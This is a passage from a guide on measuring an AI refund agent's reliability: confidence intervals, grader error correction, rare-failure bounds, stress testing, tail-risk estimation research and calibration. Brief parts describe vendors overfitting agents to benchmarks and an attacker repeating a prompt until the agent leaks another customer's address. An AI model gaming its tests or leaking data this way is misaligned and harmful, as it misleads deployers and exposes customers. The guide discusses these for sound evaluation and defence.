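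Vendors can also tune a product to a test without intending to deceive anyone. If the vendor's engineers adjust the agent's instructions until it handles 600 sample cases well, its score on those cases no longer shows how it will do on others. The retailer should therefore share only some of its cases with the vendor for development and keep the rest on its own systems until the final test. It should also check whether the contract lets the vendor store test requests or train on them. If it does, the cases the retailer held back are hidden from the vendor only until they are first used.

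The retailer can fool itself in the same way. Suppose it tries ten versions of the agent's instructions on the same 600 cases, and all ten have a true failure rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, the best version will have about 22 failures on average, or 3.7%, by luck alone. The retailer has to test the chosen version on fresh cases to get an unbiased estimate of its failure rate.

NIST now applies the same principle to public testing. In July 2026 it launched a programme that grades models on data reserved for the purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme will initially focus on models that handle images as well as text, so a retailer buying a refund agent will have to keep its own hidden cases for now.

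### How precise the failure rate is

Thirty failures in 600 cases is 5%, but another 600 cases from the same profile would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the retailer repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is:

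[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed failure rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.05 and n = 600, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 7.0%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 3.3% to 6.7%. It becomes unreliable when failures are few, and after a test with no failures it gives an interval of zero width.

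At $80 an error and 10,000 requests a month, a failure rate of 3.5% to 7.0% means losing $28,000 to $56,000 a month. Having staff review every case would cost $40,000, which is inside that range. So after testing 600 cases, the retailer still can't be sure whether the agent's errors cost more than full review, even if reviewers miss nothing. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. With 120 failures in 2,400 cases, the interval would be 4.2% to 5.9%.

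The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the retailer had only 120 real requests and wrote five versions of each to reach 600. If the agent misreads the policy on one version, it will probably misread it on the other four, so the extra versions add less information than new requests would. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

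In this formula, m is the number of cases in each related group, and ρ is the correlation between failures within a group. With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 600 cases provide only as much information as 200 independent cases, and the interval widens to between 2.7% and 9.0%.

Related cases can be hard to spot. Several requests may come from the same customer, concern the same faulty batch of kettles, or depend on the same paragraph of the policy. Pan, Hong and Xie warn that failure records from systems in use often vary more than independent events would, for similar reasons. The simplest remedy is to take one request from each group. If that leaves too few requests, an analyst can treat each group as a unit and calculate the interval from the differences between groups.

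NIST AI 800-3, a statistical report separate from the two drafts, examines a more powerful method. The report distinguishes a model's accuracy on the test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which NIST calls generalised accuracy. The retailer wants generalised accuracy, since next month's customers won't send the same 600 requests. NIST estimates it with generalised linear mixed models, which account for some questions being harder than others. Using results from 22 language models and three public benchmarks, NIST found that in many cases this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The gain depends on choosing a suitable statistical model, so a retailer without a statistician may do better with simple grouping.

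### Why each case needs several runs

Suppose a steady agent always fails on the same 5% of cases and succeeds on the rest, while an erratic agent has a 5% chance of failing each time it runs a case. If the retailer runs 600 cases once, each agent will fail about 30 times, and the results will look the same.

Running each case five times distinguishes the two agents. The steady agent succeeds in all five runs on 95% of cases, while the erratic agent does so on only about 77%, because its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

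Rabanser and colleagues summarise this with their outcome-consistency score:

C = (1/T) × Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of cases, and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on case t. For the steady agent, every pₜ is 0 or 1, so every squared term is 1 and C is 1. For the erratic agent, every pₜ is 0.95, so C is (1.9 − 1)² = 0.81.

The 0.81 uses the agent's true success rate on each case, and five runs give only a rough estimate of that. Many cases will pass all five times by chance and look perfectly consistent. The erratic agent would therefore score about 0.85 on average over five runs and 0.87 over three. A deployer shouldn't compare scores from different numbers of runs without correcting them. With K runs of each case, the correction is:

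corrected C = (K × C − 1) / (K − 1)

For five runs and a score of 0.848, this gives (4.24 − 1)/4 = 0.81.

An erratic agent is easier to exploit than a steady one. If it wrongly approves a fraudulent claim 5% of the time, a customer who submits the claim 14 times has about an even chance of getting the money. A steady agent would refuse the claim all 14 times, unless it was one the agent always gets wrong. A limit on repeat claims would therefore help more with the erratic agent.

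Extra runs don't replace extra cases. Five runs of 600 cases produce 3,000 results, but for the steady agent the last four runs only repeat the first, so the correct interval is still 3.5% to 7.0%. Treating the results as 3,000 independent cases would wrongly narrow it to 4.3% to 5.8%. If the retailer had a budget for only 3,000 runs and plenty of cases, it would get the most precise failure rate by running 3,000 different cases once each. But preparing a case takes staff time and rerunning it is usually cheap, so several runs of a smaller set are often better value. The retailer could also run every case once and repeat only a random subset to measure consistency.

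Each run must start from the same state. If a refund is issued in the test database during the first run, the order will already be refunded when the second run starts. The retailer should also use the settings it plans to use in production. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that testing at temperature zero may overestimate reliability where a higher temperature gives better accuracy. Some runs should take place at busy times, because server load can change a model's output.

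### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Five runs of 600 cases are a lot for people to read, so many deployers would use an automated grader, often another language model. The grader will miss some failures and report others that didn't happen.

Suppose it reports failures in 8% of cases. Earlier checks showed that it catches 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and passes 96% of good cases (its specificity). The 8% is a mixture of real failures that it caught and good cases that it wrongly failed:

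reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.86 ≈ 4.7%

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. The correction is large here because good cases greatly outnumber bad ones. In 10,000 cases with a true failure rate of 4.7%, the grader would catch about 420 failures and wrongly flag about 380 good cases. Nearly half of the cases it flags would be good, even though it grades about 96% of good cases correctly.

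The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the grader passed 98% of good cases, the same 8% would mean a true rate of 6.8%. If it passed 93%, the true rate would be 1.2%. A retailer that guessed the specificity could therefore be wrong about the failure rate by a factor of five. If the formula gives a negative rate, the grader has reported fewer failures than the assumed specificity would produce through false alarms alone. Chance can cause this in a small sample, but the assumed specificity may also be wrong for these cases.

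To measure the grader's errors, people have to judge some of the same cases without seeing its verdicts. These must include cases it passed, since that is where any failures it missed will be. In a test of 600 cases, a reported failure rate of 8% means the grader failed 48 and passed 552. Suppose staff review all 48 and find 25 real failures, then review a random 200 of the passes and find one more. One in 200 suggests about 2.8 failures among all 552 passes, so the estimated total is 27.8 failures, or 4.6% of cases. The grader caught 25 of those 27.8, so its sensitivity is about 90%. It wrongly failed 23 of about 572 good cases, so its specificity is about 96%.

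This estimate depends heavily on how many missed failures staff find. If they had found three among the 200 passes instead of one, the estimated failure rate would be 5.5% and the sensitivity only 75%. Any extra staff time would be best used to review more passes.

The correction also adds uncertainty. Even if the retailer knew the grader's error rates exactly, the 95% interval around 4.7% would run from about 2.1% to 7.2%. The interval would be considerably narrower if all 600 cases were graded perfectly.

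A grader's error rates apply only to the kind of work on which people checked them. It may judge routine returns well and warranty claims badly, so the retailer should look at its errors by type of request. A new version of the agent may make subtler mistakes that the grader catches less often. If the same model runs both the agent and the grader, both may misread the same sentence in the policy, and the grader will then pass the agent's mistake. Where ordinary code can check a result, such as whether a payment matches the amount in the answer key, the retailer should use code and leave only the harder judgements to a model.

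People miss failures too, so the staff who check the grader should have time to look up the order and the warehouse's record. Two of them should judge each difficult case independently.

### From counts to losses

A failure rate gives a $5 mistake the same weight as a data leak. To budget for failures, the retailer needs the failure rate and average loss for each severity class. Multiplying the two for each class and adding the results gives the expected loss per request. The invented figures below split the agent's 500 ordinary errors a month into two classes and add one severe failure per 10,000 requests.

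| Severity class | Example | Failures a month | Average loss | Average monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Refuses a refund that staff later pay | 300 | $20 | $6,000 |
| Moderate | Pays a refund that isn't due | 200 | $170 | $34,000 |
| Severe | Exposes customer data | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Severe failures make up 0.2% of all failures but a third of the average loss. An upgrade could therefore lower the failure rate and still leave the retailer worse off. If a new model made only 300 ordinary errors a month, at the same average cost of $80 each, but exposed customer data three times instead of once, the monthly loss would rise from $60,000 to $84,000.

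The severe losses would also be uneven. For independent failures that average one a month, the chance of k of them in a month is:

P(k) = e⁻¹ / k!

As before, about 37% of months would have no severe failures, but 26% would have two or more. About one month in 50 would have at least four, which would cost $80,000 or more. The total would still vary widely over a year. The retailer would expect 12 severe failures a year, but in about 19 years out of 20 the number would be between 6 and 19, costing $120,000 to $380,000.

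The estimate of ordinary losses is less certain than the failure count alone implies, because some failures cost more than others. If the 30 failures in the test were 18 minor and 12 moderate, a few more moderate ones would raise the total considerably. Allowing for this widens the estimated range from $28,000–$56,000 a month to roughly $21,000–$59,000.

The retailer can't get the rate of severe failures from this test. If one request in 10,000 fails severely, 600 cases have only a 6% chance of including a severe failure, so seeing none wouldn't show that the rate is zero. The loss per severe failure also has to come from other sources, such as past incidents, lawyers and insurers, and a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

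Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare, catastrophic harm. They want deployers to treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint. Their severity scale would still understate the retailer's problem. It weights a high-severity violation only four times as heavily as a low-severity one (1 versus 0.25), while the retailer's data exposure costs 250 times as much as its average ordinary error. Dollar weights would preserve that difference, though they are harder to agree on.

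### Signs of a bad measurement

If a vendor tells the retailer that its refund agent succeeds on 98% of requests, that figure could be accurate but of little use.

The vendor's figure may come from a public benchmark that the vendor has used for months. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that makes tests for AI models, told FedScoop that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Scale benefits from demand for new tests, but the o3 case shows the problem is real. The retailer should ask when the test cases became public and whether the agent had internet access during the test.

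The cases may also have been easy. In the equal sample above, the agent failed on 2.5% of requests about unwanted items, so a test of only those requests would show a 97.5% success rate, even though the agent fails on 5.1% of the retailer's full range of requests. A team can make a test set too easy by accident, for example by dropping every case its own staff disagreed on. A vendor that can't give results by type of case probably doesn't know how hard its test was.

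A result reported without the number of runs is another warning sign, because it may come from one run or from the best of several. Some developers count a case as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. By that measure, the erratic agent would score 99.99% with three attempts, because a case would count as failed only if all three attempts failed. This makes sense for a programmer who can try three suggested repairs and keep the one that works. The retailer's agent gets only one attempt before it sends the money, so the retailer should ask how often the agent gets the same case right on every attempt.

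Vendors sometimes report the number of incidents instead of the rate. Twelve wrongful payments in a year would be an excellent record for an agent that handled ten million requests, but a much weaker one for an agent that handled a thousand. Pan, Hong and Xie therefore use incident reports that omit the total number of requests to study causes, but not to calculate rates.

Finally, the vendor's 98% is a single average, and Princeton researchers told NIST in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that accuracy alone is not enough. For the retailer, the remaining 2% could be 200 small mistakes a month, costing $16,000 at $80 each. If two of those 200 were data exposures instead, the monthly loss would be almost $56,000 at the same 98% accuracy.

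## Searching for rare and severe failures

The retailer's 600 test cases were too few to measure how often the refund agent exposes customer data. If no exposures occur in a test, the retailer can still calculate an upper limit on the rate from the number of cases it ran.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose every request has the same chance p of a severe failure, independently of the others. The chance that n test cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

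(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The following table applies this to the retailer's 10,000 requests a month and $20,000 loss per exposure.

| Clean cases | 95% upper limit on the rate | Severe failures a month at that limit | Monthly loss at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 in 200 | 50 | $1,000,000 |
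| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $200,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | $20,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | $2,000 |

So even if 3,000 cases contain no severe failures, there could still be about ten a month. The true rate may be far lower, even zero. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, the retailer would need 300,000 cases without a severe failure, which is 30 months of requests. If staff had to check each case at $4, the retailer would spend $1.2 million to rule out a loss of more than $2,000 a month.

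A good agent can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate were 1 in 300,000, a third of the limit the retailer wanted to show, it would have a 63% chance of at least one severe failure in 300,000 cases. One failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the retailer then repairs the fault, it has a new system and has to restart the count of clean cases from zero.

The bound holds only for independent cases drawn from the operational profile, so repeated runs of the same case don't count. The testers also have to notice a severe failure when one occurs. If their checks catch only 65% of severe failures, the upper limit after 3,000 apparently clean cases is about 1 in 650, or 15 a month.

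### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Some software has to meet much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, such as a flight. A single copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure would be too few for a precise estimate of the failure rate.

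Testing can still take impractically long when engineers repair each fault they find, track how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this method with published data on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The fitted curve implied that the program needed 23 repairs to reach the target, and that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

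Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either, because it relies on separately written versions of a program failing independently. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify that assumption at these rates, because a rare joint failure is as hard to observe as any other rare failure.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), distinguishes between achieving a very low failure rate and demonstrating it. They observe that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers of the most critical software don't usually supply a rigorous demonstration. A system could therefore be as safe as its makers say without anyone being able to know it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that people can claim with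 scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The retailer's problem is easier than NASA's. A rate of 1 in 100,000 requests is a modest target, and Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. They calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for the one-in-a-billion target if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. The refund agent is closer to this case than to a flight computer. At one minute a request, 100 copies could process 300,000 requests in about two days.

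The harder part would be finding 300,000 fresh requests and judging the results. Butler and Finelli note that judging results often takes longer than running the program. A language model could write the requests quickly, but the retailer wouldn't know whether they resembled real ones in the ways that cause severe failures.

### Adding what the retailer already knows

A clean record is also a weak guide to the future when there is nothing else to go on. Suppose the retailer began with no information and treated every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean cases, the chance that the next m are also clean would be:

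(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 clean cases, the chance of a severe failure in the next 3,000 would be about one in two, and the retailer receives that many requests in nine days.

The retailer usually does know something before testing. Bayesian inference combines this prior knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate (a full prior distribution), which no engineer can honestly supply. Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less. It grew out of work such as *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), which starts from the view that people can rarely make a reliability claim with certainty and that expert judgement will continue to play a part.

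In a simple version, the expert states one belief: a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some small value ε. The retailer wants to claim that the rate is no higher than a larger value b. The method then fills in everything the expert left unsaid in the least favourable way. It assumes that if the expert is right, the rate is exactly ε, and that if the expert is wrong, the rate is only just above b, where a bad agent is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean cases, the confidence that the rate is at most b is at least:

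θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose the expert's belief is about a rate of 1 in a million, and the retailer wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | None |

If the expert is only 50% confident, the retailer saves no test cases compared with the 300,000 that the simple bound requires. If the expert is 95% confident, the retailer doesn't need to run the test at all, which is a good reason to check what that confidence is based on. The method makes conservative assumptions about anything the expert leaves unspecified, but it uses the expert's stated beliefs without checking them.

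The prior must therefore be based on evidence that is specific to the failure and separate from the test cases. For data exposure, the retailer could review the code that restricts each database query to one customer's orders, try to get around that restriction, and use a long record of the same restriction working in its online shop. A vendor's assurance or a high benchmark score provides little evidence about exposures. Because the model's behaviour is so hard to inspect, most of the useful evidence will concern the ordinary software around it.

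### Looking where failures are likely

A random sample of the retailer's customer requests contains mostly ordinary ones, so a tester who wants to find faults quickly can instead create the conditions in which the agent is most likely to fail. Pan and colleagues take three methods of accelerated testing from reliability engineering: running more tasks in less time, making the inputs harder, and making the environment worse, for example by breaking tools. They recommend starting with normal conditions and then testing the edges of the operating envelope.

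Rewording a request exposes decisions that depend on phrasing instead of facts. If the agent approves "the kettle arrived cracked" and refuses "there's a crack in the kettle I got", the tester has found a fault without needing to know which answer is right. Changing the format of the data an agent reads exposes similar faults. An order dated 03/04/2026 may be from March 4 or April 3, and an agent that mistakes the March date for the April one could pay a refund a month after the return window closed.

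Rabanser and colleagues score such tests by the share of its original accuracy that the agent keeps, capped at 1. This score can hide a severe new failure from the retailer. If the new wording turns one wrongful refusal into a correct payment and one correct payment into a data exposure, accuracy stays the same and the score is 1. A deployer should compare the results case by case and check how severe each new failure is.

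Injecting faults into tools shows how the agent and its safeguards behave when a tool fails. The tester can make a tool crash, return nothing, or return a wrong value. If the tester marks a missing parcel as received, the agent can't detect the error from that record, so the test shows whether a later check would stop the payment. Pan and colleagues want such tests to verify that the system detects, contains and recovers from the fault. They also cite a driving simulation in which researchers injected errors into the software modules that detect objects and locate the car. Errors in one module triggered errors in others, so models that assumed the modules failed independently fitted the results worse.

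Boundary cases reveal misread rules. The retailer should try purchases made 30 and 31 days ago, refunds of $200.00 and $200.01, and a purchase made just before midnight in another time zone. A random sample would contain few such cases, so an agent that treats "within 30 days" as "about a month" would pass nearly all of the sample.

Some failures occur only when two unusual conditions are present at once. The nine runs below vary four factors together. In each run, the agent should make exactly one payment, for the correct amount.

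| Run | Customer's message | Payment system | Age of purchase | Refund due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | Normal | 10 days | $5 |
| 2 | Plain | Times out once | 29 days | $60 |
| 3 | Plain | Confirms late | 30 days | $200 |
| 4 | Reworded | Normal | 29 days | $200 |
| 5 | Reworded | Times out once | 30 days | $5 |
| 6 | Reworded | Confirms late | 10 days | $60 |
| 7 | Sent twice | Normal | 30 days | $60 |
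| 8 | Sent twice | Times out once | 10 days | $200 |
| 9 | Sent twice | Confirms late | 29 days | $5 |

Every pair of settings appears together somewhere in the table. Testing all 81 combinations would take nine times as many runs. A tester who started from run 1 and changed one factor at a time would also need nine runs, but would never combine a message sent twice with a late confirmation.

In run 9, the agent pays the refund, but the order doesn't show it yet because the confirmation is late. The customer's second message then starts a new decision with a new number, and the agent pays again. The control on the retailer's worksheet rejects any decision number already paid, so it stops the agent's own retries but not this second payment. The retailer could fix this by giving each returned item a number that stays the same across messages. Nine runs can still miss a failure that needs three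 particular settings at once, and covering every set of three would take 27 runs.

### Why a failure rate under stress is not a rate in use

Suppose the retailer repeats run 9 with 200 different orders and the agent pays twice in 10 of them. The 5% failure rate applies only when a customer writes twice and the confirmation is late. To estimate the failure rate in actual use, the retailer has to multiply 5% by the share of orders that meet both conditions.

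If 1% of confirmations are late, 2% of customers write twice, and the two are unrelated, they will coincide in 1 request in 5,000. Double payments will then occur in 1 request in 100,000, or about once every ten months. But customers who hear nothing are likely to write again. If half of those with late confirmations do so, the two conditions will coincide in 1 request in 200, and the retailer will make 2.5 double payments a month. The stress test alone cannot show which rate is correct.

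The simulated fault may also differ from the real one. A tester might delay a single confirmation by a minute, whereas a real outage could delay hundreds by an hour. Pan and colleagues therefore want field observations to confirm such results before anyone uses them to estimate failure rates. But a deployer can act on a stress test without knowing the failure rate, as the retailer can by fixing the double payment it found.

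### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate rates of rare behaviour without running hundreds of thousands of cases. A model may answer a request safely almost every time but still have a small chance of answering it badly, which they call the request's elicitation probability. They measure this probability for each request, which lets them compare requests that all look safe in a single run and extrapolate from the riskiest.

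They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test and, for each one, calculate the share of requests that score at least as high. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggest that the logarithm of this share should fall in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line and extend it. If Q is the score that only 1 request in n exceeds, and a and b are the fitted slope and intercept, then:

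log(1/n) = aQ + b

Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 requests and finds that one in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing a certain failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. If p is the chance of failure, −log p shrinks by a third between these two points. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 should have about a 4.6% chance of failure, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

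Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, which suggests that some of the other forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

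To save computation, most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence, although dangerous advice can take many forms. A smaller experiment sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In that experiment, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

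The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that the ten riskiest test requests already lie on the straight part of the curve. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when customers change their behaviour, and their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the sample. A more basic problem for the retailer is that it would need to run each request many times, and if none led to a data exposure, it would have no scores to fit a line to.

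Later methods use importance sampling, which concentrates testing where failures are common and then corrects for the uneven selection. If a tester picks a case with probability Q and it would occur in use with probability P, each failure on that case counts as P/Q failures. The retailer's correction to its equal sample worked in a similar way.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to simple mathematics problems with variable names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few values. On one problem, 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, a small model, occurred when a fraction was 2/7. The model repeatedly calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The paper's search program starts with random values, records which ones lead to failures, and picks those more often in the next round. It still tries some random values to avoid missing other failures.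 In the best case, random testing needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision. On another problem, it needed 4 to 16 times as many.

The retailer could copy this approach by writing template requests, varying the price, product, age of purchase and payment method, and using ordinary code to calculate the correct refund. This would find failures that depend on those values, such as a mistake about one unusual discount, but not those that depend on a strange story from a customer. The method also has to find some failures first to learn from. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures, and those excluded cases are the most like the retailer's data exposures.

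*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model's answers to the same request vary. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of them got at least one harmful answer. To estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights (the learned numbers inside it), which customers of commercial models don't have.

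They also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a bad answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings. A retailer that tested one wording thousands of times could therefore badly misjudge the risk of a bad answer when the same request is worded differently.

Angell and colleagues report that estimates from 30% of their reworded requests reliably predicted the worst risks in the other 70%. But they randomly split 25 rewordings of each request between the two groups, so nearly every request in the second group also appeared in the first in a different wording. This overlap made prediction easier than it would be for next month's new requests.

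*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of rare, severe failures. The method needs only a model's answers, so customers could use it on commercial models. It searches in stages for prompts that produce increasingly severe failures. Suppose each stage keeps the tenth of the prompts that produce the worst answers and generates new prompts like them. If 20% of the prompts reach the severe threshold after three such stages, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The researchers obtained estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

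The researchers measured the probability of extremely long answers on all 12 of their models and of repetitive answers on ten. Both could increase a deployer's computing bill. But a mathematical procedure generated the prompts, and the researchers warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often such answers occur in use. They are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest method, which samples only from the original model and needs no extra training. As the model writes, the method periodically shifts sampling towards the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event. Liu and colleagues report that it estimates rare events on safety tasks more efficiently and reliably than direct sampling.

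None of these five studies measured a business agent that takes a series of actions with tools. For now, a deployer can use them to decide where to look for failures and to compare models, but they don't replace the 3/n bound for estimating an upper limit on the failure rate in the deployer's own process.

### When an attacker chooses the case

Failure rates in ordinary use don't apply to attackers, who can look for a request that works and send it repeatedly. If a certain message gets the agent to reveal another customer's address in 1 run in 1,000, someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. They may also share the message, and a failure that ordinary customers would trigger once in a century could then happen every day.

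The retailer should hire people to attack the agent, a practice known as red teaming, and fix what they find. If they find nothing, the retailer has learned that a team with those skills couldn't break the agent in the time available. Eshra and colleagues point out that red teaming shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failure is over a given range of prompts.

### What to claim and when to stop testing

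After 3,000 clean cases, the retailer might write: "This version of the agent handled 3,000 independent requests, drawn from last year's operational profile, and exposed no customer data. The 95% upper limit is 1 exposure in 1,000 requests, provided that future requests are similar and our checks would have detected any exposure." It can also list the stress tests and attacks it tried and what it repaired. It shouldn't call the agent safe from exposures or use the share of stress tests passed to estimate how often exposures will occur.

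More testing is worthwhile when the result could change what the retailer does. For a failure that costs $500, going from 600 to 3,000 cases could do that, because the upper limit on the monthly loss would fall from $25,000 to $5,000. For a $20,000 exposure, the same extra cases would still leave a possible loss of $200,000 a month, so the retailer would do better to restrict the agent to the current customer's orders. It can then test the restriction, which is much easier to check than a language model because it is ordinary code.

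A program that can recognise a severe failure during a test can often also block it in use. If the test software detects exposures by comparing the records the agent opened with the customer's account, the retailer can run the same comparison before the agent sends each reply. How often the agent attempts an exposure then matters less than how often the comparison misses one.

The retailer already has a daily limit of $30,000 on payments, but it still has to decide whether it could bear several days of losses at that limit before someone noticed. If testing can't rule out a severe failure from an action and no limit can make the damage bearable, the retailer should leave that action to its staff.

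## Testing whether individual failures can be foreseen or caught

The retailer can send refunds to staff when its agent seems likely to get them wrong, or have a person or a second model check each decision before the money goes out. Either safeguard can look convincing and still stop few failures, so the retailer should test both on cases where it already knows the right answer.

### Scoring a warning

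Suppose the agent states its confidence in ten invented decisions, and staff then work out which were right.

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 2 | 1 | 67% | 3 points |
| 40% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 10 points |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the success rate, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

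calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

N is the total number of cases, and group b has n_b cases, a success rate of y_b and an average confidence of c_b. The result for the ten cases is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). To draw the curve, a tester moves the confidence threshold and plots the share of failures it flags against the share of successes it flags with them. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random success has higher confidence than a random failure, counting ties as half:

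AUROC = (pairs in which the success ranks higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Seven successes and three failures make 21 success-failure pairs. The success ranks higher in 10 pairs and ties in 7. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 13.5/21, or 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ties are common if an agent keeps stating the same few numbers. The formula Rabanser and colleagues print gives ties no credit, so the AUROC here would be 0.48. A deployer comparing two published scores should check how each counts ties.

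The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A correct decision at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten cases add up to 2.04, so the average score is 0.204, where 0 is perfect. If the agent had always stated its overall success rate, 70%, it would have scored 0.21, so its confidence levels are hardly more informative than that average.

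If the agent reports 95% confidence on all 10,000 requests and gets 95% of them right, its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.0475, both of which look excellent. But its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to review. A second agent that reports 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong has worse calibration but an AUROC of 1, so the retailer could catch every error by sending everything below 99% to staff.

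Poor calibration is also much easier to fix than poor discrimination. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve from stated confidence to actual success. This cut the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC stayed at 0.58 because the curve doesn't change how cases rank by confidence.

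### Setting the threshold for automation

Under selective automation, the agent acts alone on the cases where its confidence is highest, and staff handle the rest. To choose the cut-off, the retailer ranks test cases by confidence and calculates the error rate for each share it might automate. These invented figures match the earlier warning-flag example, in which the riskiest 20% of requests contained 80% of the errors.

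| Share automated | Errors among automated requests | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 of 5,000 | 0.5% |
| 80% | 100 of 8,000 | 1.25% |
| 90% | 225 of 9,000 | 2.5% |
| 100% | 500 of 10,000 | 5% |

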